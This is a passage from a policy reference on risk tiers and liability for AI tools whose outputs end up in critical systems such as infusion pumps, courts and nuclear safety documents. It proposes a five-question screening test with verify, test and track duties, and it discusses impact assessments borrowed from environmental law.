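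Risk tiers and liability also affect each other. Under the Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the injury that occurred. If lawmakers required providers to test coding assistants on dosing code, an injured patient could invoke this presumption by showing that a provider had not done so. Without such a rule, the patient has to show that the product was less safe than the public was entitled to expect.

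### What AI scholars have taken from environmental law

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments Report*, by Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, proposes an AI impact assessment for public agencies that resembles environmental assessment and helps affected communities judge whether a system's use is acceptable. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability, from the Ground Up* draws a lesson from the National Environmental Policy Act, which gave scientists and affected communities a part in the process so that lawmakers did not have to become experts on every pollutant. For the infusion pump, the equivalent would be to involve nurses, who know that some patients' charts give weights in pounds.

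*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) addresses harm to society that is hard to express as harm to one person. It takes three mechanisms from environmental law: mandatory impact assessments with public feedback, independent monitoring of AI's effects on society, and rights to information, participation and access to courts that do not depend on proof of individual harm. Such rights would be useful for artifacts because a patients' association, for example, would not have to find someone who had received an overdose before asking a provider how often its assistant leaves out unit conversions.

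The main worry is that assessment becomes paperwork. Selbst points out in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that only a system's creators have the necessary expertise and information, so firms will inevitably have some discretion and the process needs their willing cooperation. When the harm comes through an artifact, the information is also split between firms. The provider can measure how often its assistant makes a mistake, while the manufacturer knows what the pump must do, so each could complete an accurate assessment that misses the danger.

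*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) finds a related weakness in environmental impact statements. Agencies documented effects in increments, so policymakers could judge them only piecemeal. A provider that filed a separate assessment for every release of its assistant could create the same problem.

AI assessment has not yet solved these problems. *Position* (2026), which argues for a less human-centred approach to AI, cites reviews that found impact assessments lack methods for anticipating indirect and cumulative effects. It gives the example of drones that reduce pesticide use. The drones perform well when measured in the field, but small farmers can't afford them, so they may help large farms take over and spread the single-crop farming that depends on pesticides.

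### A short screening test

The following test is this reference's own construction, and no regulator uses it. It borrows from all four positions and asks five questions:

1. **Does the output become part of something?** If it does not last beyond the session, the test ends.
2. **How critical is the host system?** It is critical if its failure could kill or seriously injure someone, wrongly take away a person's rights, or cut off an essential service.
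3. **Does anyone independently verify the output?** The check must not rely on the tool, and the person who checks must know what the host system needs. A click on "approve" is not enough.
4. **Is the destination foreseeable?** The provider may be able to tell from its own marketing or from the customer's request.
5. **How many host systems share the source?** The number matters most if they could fail together.

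The answers can lead to three duties:

- **Verify:** if the host system is critical, whoever puts the artifact into it must verify the artifact independently or qualify the tool.
- **Test:** if the provider can foresee a critical host system, it must test the tool for that use and share the results with customers.
- **Track:** if many host systems share the source and a common fault could do critical harm, the provider must look for recurring faults and warn customers.

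The test gives no overall score, because averaging a high score for danger with a low score for foreseeability would hide both. A tool with none of these duties stays in the lowest tier.

### Six tools

All six tools here produce artifacts that last, so the table starts with the second question.

| Tool | Critical host system? | Independent check? | Foreseeable? | Shared source? | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
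| Hobbyist's code assistant | No | No | No | Yes, but little harm | None |
| Infusion-pump code generator | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes, across pump makers | Verify, test, track |
| Judgment-drafting tool | Yes | Varies by court | Yes | Yes, across courts | Verify, test, track |
| Court transcription tool | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Yes, across courts | Verify, test, track |
| General assistant that writes solar-park controllers | Only in combination | Varies | From some requests | Yes, 1,000 parks | Track; test if requests reveal the use |
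| Drafting tool for nuclear safety documents | Yes | Varies | Yes | A few plants | Verify, test |

The hobbyist uses the assistant to write a program that waters tomatoes on a balcony. Lawfare describes how people with no programming knowledge can now make software this way, often accepting code without thorough review or manual testing. That is a serious weakness in hospital software, but a fault in the hobbyist's program would kill some tomatoes. If a pump manufacturer used the same assistant, the duty to verify would apply.

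The test's results for the pump generator and the transcription tool differ from those under the EU AI Act, which probably classifies neither as high-risk. Unlike the Act, the test gives the two court tools the same duties. A court could meet the duty to verify a transcript by keeping the recording and having someone check the passages the judge relies on.

The number of host systems needs its own question because, as with the 1,000 solar parks, systems that are not critical individually can be critical together.

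Suppose a nuclear plant operator uses a drafting tool to write the document that shows how a reactor stays cool after it loses outside power. The tool writes that the backup batteries last eight hours, although the test records show four. The document controls no equipment, but the plant's staff base their emergency procedure on it. The regulator's engineers will find the error if they recalculate the figure from the test records, but not if they only check that the document is consistent, because the tool has written "eight hours" everywhere.

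This tool would probably not be high-risk under the EU AI Act either, because it does not directly protect the plant. The Product Liability Directive excludes damage from nuclear accidents to the extent that international conventions cover it. Victims may receive compensation under those conventions, but neither the Act nor the Directive would give the provider much reason to test the tool. Checking the document before anyone relies on it therefore matters more here than in the other cases.

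### Code that changes hands

The test works badly when an artifact is reused in another system. Suppose the watering program includes a timer that counts milliseconds in a 32-bit number. The counter returns to zero after 2³² milliseconds, or about 49.7 days, and the tomatoes on the balcony miss a watering. The hobbyist puts the timer online for free, and other developers copy it into their own packages. Three years later, one of those packages is in an infusion pump that hospitals rarely switch off, so the pump can run long enough for the counter to reset.

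The test gave the right answer for the balcony, but nobody has a reason to repeat it for the pump. The hobbyist doesn't know about the pump, and the assistant's provider can't see where the code went. To the pump's manufacturer, the timer looks like any other free software. Under the Product Liability Directive, the manufacturer, not the hobbyist, would be liable for a defect in the timer. An injured patient would therefore know whom to sue, but the defect could still go unnoticed until then.

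The manufacturer could catch it by asking the second and third questions about all code that goes into the pump, including code with no known connection to AI. That would be a rule about software in critical systems and no longer depend on classifying AI tools.
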